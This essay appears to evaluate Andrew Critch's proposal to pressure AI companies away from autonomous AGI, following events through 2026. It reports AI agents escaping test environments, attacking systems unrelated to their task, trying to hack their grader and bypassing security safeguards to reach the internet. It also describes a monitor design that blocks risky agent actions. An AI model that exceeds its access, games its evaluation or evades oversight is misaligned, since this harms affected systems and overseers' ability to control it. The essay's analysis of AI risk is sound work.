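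Drexler warned of a similar danger, that a collection of interacting services might start to behave like an agent that nobody had designed. He called for more research on how to avoid this. Yudkowsky and Soares give a small example involving a single model. OpenAI's o1 broke out of its test environment to fix broken tests, a method the testers had not planned when they set the task. By Critch's definition o1 was not an AAGI, yet people who want to keep AI controllable would want to know about such behaviour early. That takes measurement inside the companies, which Critch's proposal does not mention.

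### Whether outsiders can steer companies

In the LessWrong discussion of Critch's post, one reader doubted that outsiders could steer tech companies at all, because the companies are far better at influencing outsiders than the reverse. The reader wrote that people in AI policy therefore mostly try to explain the risk to decision-makers honestly and persuasively, and that a new label for tech companies could seem accusatory. The reader advised working with people already established in international policy, who know the pitfalls. Someone replied briefly, quoting the remarks about steering and labels and agreeing with them "generally".

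Much of Critch's proposal is also explanation, so the objection applies mainly to the shaming. Explaining and shaming can interfere with each other, since a company that expects public criticism has a reason to tell outsiders less. But pressure from staff sometimes works. In 2018, after thousands of employees protested, Google decided not to renew a contract to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon, though other contractors continued the work.

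The same reader argued that governments regard AI as critical to national security and that autonomous weapons are now central to nuclear deterrence. The claim about deterrence goes too far, since people still command nuclear forces. But military interest weakens Critch's case to regulators, because officials whose government buys autonomous weapons will not readily believe that autonomous systems are mainly useful to terrorists. Critch could answer that a weapon that obeys its commanders is controllable. Officials would then need a way to tell when a system is no longer controllable, which he did not provide.

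### Safe products and dangerous competition

The proposal also needs to be reconciled with Critch's own Production Web, the 2021 story in which automated companies gradually push people out. That story starts with software that is useful to the companies that buy it, the kind of product he praised a year later. Nobody has to set out to build an AAGI. Each company hands more decisions to software because its rivals are doing the same. The story could still have begun if every company had sold only useful, controllable services, and for a long time no company would have built anything that Critch's campaign condemns.

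In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Critch had warned that acting on single systems or companies might be harder than changing the structure of society. In his example of a group walking to a restaurant, it can be easier to persuade everyone not to go than to persuade one person. The 2022 proposal partly follows this reasoning. If most AI scientists refuse to work on AAGI, every company that recruits them is affected, and none falls behind its rivals by complying. But the stigma covers only AAGI, so companies remain under the same pressure to give ordinary software more authority.

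Drexler expected executives to resist that pressure and keep strategic decisions for themselves, because they would gain little by giving them up and might lose a great deal. In Critch's scenario, boards give them up because consulting the board slows the company down. Neither man had evidence from companies that had faced the choice. Drexler's reasoning is convincing for a company that has time to deliberate, but less so for one losing customers to a competitor that has stopped deliberating.

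Critch had earlier set a higher standard than usefulness and control, one that a management assistant could fail even if it completely satisfied its buyer. In reply to readers of his 2020 post, he argued that giving everyone AI that serves its own user well might hasten a destructive outcome, because people would fight over what the systems were doing and whether they were fair. He wanted AI that fits into society, meaning that people other than its owner should be able to see how it works and that it is beneficial and fair.

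Critch acknowledged the gap at the end of the 2022 post, where he wrote that his suggestions would not make people safe from AI, referred readers to the Production Web, and called cooperation on safety across laboratories and jurisdictions "paramount". He did not explain how outsiders could bring about that cooperation. Shaming companies is a poor way to do it, because each can truthfully say that its competitors would not slow down either.

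## How Critch's strategy changed and what pressure on AI companies achieved, 2023–2026

By October 2024 Critch was running a healthcare company and working on the problem of controlling AI for a day or a day and a half each week. In *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech*, Critch (2024) explained why, and put the odds of disaster far higher than he had in 2021.

He thought there was an 80 percent chance that somebody would develop AGI before the end of 2029, and a 15 percent chance that humanity would survive the development of AI. He saw a 35 percent chance that people would lose control of one of the first AGI systems and die out as a result, with most of that risk falling before 2030. He gave another 50 percent chance to extinction through what he called industrial dehumanization, in which people keep control at first but gradually automate enough industries to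 sustain an economy without humans. Pollution, exhausted resources or war would then kill the last people between 2040 and 2050. This is the Production Web scenario with dates added. The two risks don't overlap in his count, so if people survive the first, the chance that the second kills them is 50/65, or about 77 percent.

These are personal judgements, as were his 2021 odds of at least 10 percent for a gradual loss of control and at most about 3 percent for a takeover by a single actor. The categories don't match exactly, but he had clearly become more worried about both kinds of danger.

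He also had a new explanation for why people would let it happen. In the Production Web, competition compels each board to go along. In 2024 Critch expected between 1 and 10 percent of people to go along willingly, out of an attitude he named "successionism", the acceptance of machines as a species that will replace humanity. Based on conversations with hundreds of colleagues, he guessed that more than 1 percent of AI developers, and perhaps as many as 10 percent, felt this way. Aligning AI with its owners would not protect people if those owners were successionists.

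A related dispute took place inside Anthropic in November 2026. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) described a view among some employees that humanity will safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. The view is hotly contested, and the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, rejected the idea that people should surrender their free will to AI. Employees who expect a safe handover are not successionists in Critch's sense, although the process he feared would also begin with a handover.

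### From arguments to products

Critch now wanted regulation that allowed a wide range of AI uses but strictly banned fully automated AI research and development. In 2022 he had hoped to shame companies out of building something useless. Shame would not work against automated research, which is about the most useful thing an AI company could own, so a legal ban makes more sense.

His other remedy was to build up industries that serve people and have no value to machines, such as healthcare, farming, education and entertainment. Companies in these industries would have a commercial interest in keeping people alive and would lobby for their survival. Critch called this aim regulatory capture by humanity, meaning people would bend the rules in their own favour as a powerful industry does. His own company collects a patient's medical records, researches a health question and helps the patient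 prepare for a doctor's appointment.

Critch's 2022 plan consisted almost entirely of arguments addressed to other people. Two years later, he thought that the release of GPT-4 as a product had done far more to make policymakers aware of AGI than all the written warnings. But he said he had become convinced in 2021 that he should work through business, so he already believed this when he wrote the steering post. In both plans, he also wanted companies to make products that help people.

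He kept to this in a December 2025 interview on the Existential Hope Podcast, *Andrew Critch on what AGI might look like in practice*. He argued that building helpful products today is the best preparation for AGI, and that people should agree on basic good and bad behaviour instead of searching for the best values to give AI. He also thought an advanced intelligence trained on human culture would probably find killing humans "mean". That is a reason for hope about the first AGI systems, but less so about industrial dehumanization, which could kill people without anyone intending it.

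### What readers doubted

One reader asked how people could keep capturing the regulators without economic, political or military power to enforce it. Critch replied that they couldn't, and that people must keep some power over machines. He said they still have some in healthcare because they are its final customers. His reply doesn't explain how those customers will pay. Patients, insurers and governments fund care out of wages, profits and taxes, and in an economy that no longer needs people, most people may have little income. The healthcare industry would then have little money for lobbying.

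A related objection was that machines multiply so easily that anything specific to humans will soon be a tiny part of the economy. Another reader called the balance between industries serving people and industries serving AI suspiciously abstract, and offered to bet that a flaw would appear once Critch worked the plan out in concrete detail.

The reader who had asked about power also doubted that industrial dehumanization was a separate danger, arguing that technology advanced enough to cause it would probably kill everyone faster in some other way. Critch agreed about extinctions completed within ten years. His extra 50 percent covered slower ones, except those that began with a loss of control, which he had already counted.

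Readers disagreed about whether anyone could prevent AI from rapidly improving itself. One expected that even if large training runs stopped worldwide, better algorithms and hardware would make self-improving AI possible on home computers in about ten years, and governments would have to start confiscating those computers. Another replied that even a one-year pause would substantially improve humanity's chances. Critch's figures give some support to a temporary ban, since 28 of his 35 points for loss of control fall before 2030, though a ban might only postpone that risk.

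### What agents earn

Agents that work for hours on a customer's instructions with little supervision are very useful and sell well, contrary to the steering proposal's premise that autonomous AI is of little use to the company that makes it. Anthropic reported that annualised revenue (recent sales projected over a full year) from Claude Code, its programming agent, reached $1 billion in November 2025, six months after general release, and more than $2.5 billion by February 2026. Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI models had come to write most of the code at major AI companies.

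Agents were used much less elsewhere, at least at first. In a mid-2025 McKinsey survey, 23 percent of respondents said their organisations were expanding their use of an agent somewhere in the business, and another 39 percent said theirs were experimenting with agents. Both shares have probably risen since.

All these agents take their directives from customers, so none is an autonomous AGI (AAGI) as Critch defined it. Nobody sells an AAGI, but this supports his claim only weakly, because nobody has been able to build one and customers have never had the chance to refuse it. The sales show that customers will pay to supervise less, as Branwen predicted in 2016. But so far, agents given only the broad instruction to run a business have mostly lost money.

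### The 2026 incidents

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced about a week apart that their models had broken out of test environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Both companies paused some tests while they added monitoring, PBS reported.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, described the OpenAI case known as Hugging Face, after the company that hosts AI models. A swarm of agents attacked systems unrelated to their task, which nobody had told them to attack. Individual agents sacrificed themselves for the group's success, and the swarm tried to hack the program grading it. The attack hurt no one and did little economic damage, but Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the internet. He runs Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, but he wrote that Anthropic had also had similar,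 less severe incidents.

Human error contributed to Anthropic's incidents. The company reported in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) that it had told its models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. It still judged their behaviour misaligned because they pursued their tasks recklessly and discounted evidence that the systems were real.

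People had set the tasks in these cases, so the agents were not autonomous by Critch's definition. The attempt on the grader is harder to classify. It suggests that the agents were pursuing a high score, which training rewards, more than the work the score was meant to measure. Nobody deliberately gave them that aim, and they didn't choose it in any obvious sense.

Critch's campaign would also have focused on the wrong signs, because he had warned of agents that fight to survive and these agents gave themselves up. The companies involved were building the kind of product he had recommended, but the agents' lack of a directive of their own did little to help the owners of the systems.

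### Scientists

Critch had counted on scientists to turn against autonomous AI first, and some prominent ones did. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and his colleagues proposed a "Scientist AI" that explains the world without acting in it. One part would generate theories to explain the available data, and another would weigh those theories to answer questions with probabilities. Such a system could check an ordinary agent by estimating the chance that each proposed action would cause serious harm and blocking any action whose estimated risk was too high. Bengio founded a nonprofit, LawZero, to develop the idea. But anyone could turn the predictor into an agent by asking it which action would best achieve a goal and then carrying out the answer.

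Less than three weeks earlier, Margaret Mitchell and three colleagues at Hugging Face had argued in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) that the risk to people grows as they give AI agents more control. Their scale runs from a model whose output has no effect on a program's next step to one that writes and runs new code by itself. An unsupervised programming agent is near the top of that scale, so they were objecting to products that Critch's definition allows. The leading companies continued to develop and sell such products.

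Pressure from the companies' own staff had more visible results. In July 2026, after two OpenAI models reportedly escaped a test environment, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. The signatories included Anthropic cofounders and OpenAI's chief scientist, according to *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

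On 8 September, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced he was leaving the industry. He accused both companies of racing towards self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". According to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, he thought their safety work was inadequate given the pressure the companies were under, but did not call it fake. Coxon told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, which makes a financial motive hard to find. Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, publicly supported him and estimated the risk of human extinction within a decade at more than 10 percent.

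Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, described a quieter way for researchers to influence companies. He wrote that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice drew them to Anthropic. Once a few have done so, he claimed, the other companies nearly always become more interested in that practice. This is Critch's recruitment argument, but it uses praise instead of shame. Amodei gave no figures and named no practice, and he has an interest in being believed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, liked the method but worried that candidates might cite a practice only to fit in at Anthropic.

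### The chief executives' calls for a slowdown

Four days after Coxon's announcement, Amodei called for companies to improve their models more slowly, though he did not want them to halt training. Within nine hours, Elon Musk of SpaceX, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had publicly agreed (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). Amodei proposed that independent evaluators work inside each company with access similar to an employee's, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that governments then seek agreements with authoritarian states.

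David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and wrote that if they didn't, calls for a slowdown would look like an attempt to capture the regulators. By 19 November, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had all released new models (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI #195*).

The companies made some changes to training. OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September, after an internal model bypassed security safeguards and reached the internet without permission. On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off pretraining (the first and longest stage of training) for its next model by at least six weeks, until January. Anthropic wanted the time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. It would also wait 14 days after training any model that advances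 the frontier before using it in research on more capable ones. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) noted that the company was also moving a significant number of researchers to safety work.

These delays are short. If METR's time horizons double every four months, 14 days is about a ninth of a doubling period and six weeks about a third. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, welcomed the direction but thought that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown and probably a deal with China. He wanted AI research paused as soon as possible. The waiting period falls far short of a ban, but it is the closest to what Critch asked for in 2024, because Amodei presented it as a first step towards preventing AI from improving itself without people.

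So the companies changed the timing of their training and took more care over it, but kept building the same kind of agent. The behaviour of OpenAI's own model is an obvious cause of its delay. Amodei wrote that no incident prompted Anthropic's delay. His stated reasons for his September call were faster progress since the summer and the Hugging Face incident, not Coxon. The timing makes some influence from Coxon plausible, and Amodei's title used the employees' word "pacing". But midterm elections were 51 days away and legislators were demanding action. Berkowitz suggested that publicly putting safety first might be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others.

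### The public

Critch had expected the public to need little persuading. In Pew surveys, the share of American adults more concerned than excited about AI rose from 37 percent in 2021 to 50 percent in 2025. Coxon's post then drew over 115 million views in a few days, compared with 6.1 million for Jan Leike's post making a very similar complaint when he left OpenAI in May 2024.

Lichtenberg attributed much of the difference to timing. Opinion had turned against data centres in February and March 2026, and by September 64 percent of respondents to a Reuters/Ipsos poll did not think building them rapidly was a good idea. They often worried about more everyday problems than extinction, and 77 percent were concerned about electricity prices. Lichtenberg also cited research on "availability cascades", in which people find a claim more believable because they keep hearing it. A cascade can spread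 a false warning as easily as a true one, so 115 million views are not evidence that Coxon was right.

Local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 data centre projects, worth roughly $130 billion, in the first three months of 2026. But the same data centre can train an AAGI or run a medical service, so opposing data centres gives companies no reason to prefer the medical service. After Coxon's post, politicians as far apart as Ted Cruz and Bernie Sanders took up the risk of extinction. Their attention may matter more in the long run, but no change in the kind of AI that companies build can yet be traced to it.

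### Regulators

The US government intervened in June 2026, before the September alarm. An executive order called for a voluntary framework, explicitly not a licensing requirement, that would let officials see the most advanced models up to 30 days before release. On 12 June, however, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until 1 July. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) described the result as licensing in practice. *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (Siegler, August 2026) compared the mood to a motor race under a caution flag, though the companies had no formal agreement to slow down.

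In this case the cause is clear, because the government forced Anthropic to withdraw its models. But Anthropic had already built them. The government changed when customers could use the models, and companies remained free to decide what to train next.

On 29 September, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters reported in December that the signatories had until the end of the month to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors. Neither step limits how autonomous a system may be. The accord also wasn't the reason evaluators now work inside Anthropic, since Amodei had committed the company to them 17 days before the signing. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reported that Altman had promised OpenAI would do the same, and listed pushback from President Trump among the obstacles to a coordinated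 slowdown.

### Investors

Critch had hoped that investors would come to see autonomous systems as a bad investment, but in 2026 investors were mostly paying for growth. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, described a handful of companies racing for customers and investment. Anthropic was ahead, with two consecutive profitable quarters and a claim that its potential market was worth $30 trillion. Karpf doubted that a company in that position should set the pace for everyone else.

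Altman said in September that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company. If that was the real reason, a concern for safety made investors wait. Anthropic offered its shares to the public on 19 November. Hornstein reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI 'Pacing' Spooks Some Startup Customers* that some startups that depend on the two companies' models were uneasy about the promised slowdown. Some of the commercial pressure was therefore for more speed.

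Technology shares fell sharply that autumn, and the Nasdaq index lost 5.5 percent on 5 November alone. Reuters, in *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (November 2026), attributed the fall to worries about how companies were financing AI, whether the spending would pay off, and whether the Democrats' midterm victory would slow the construction of data centres. These explanations give no sign that investors were avoiding companies whose AI might become hard to control.
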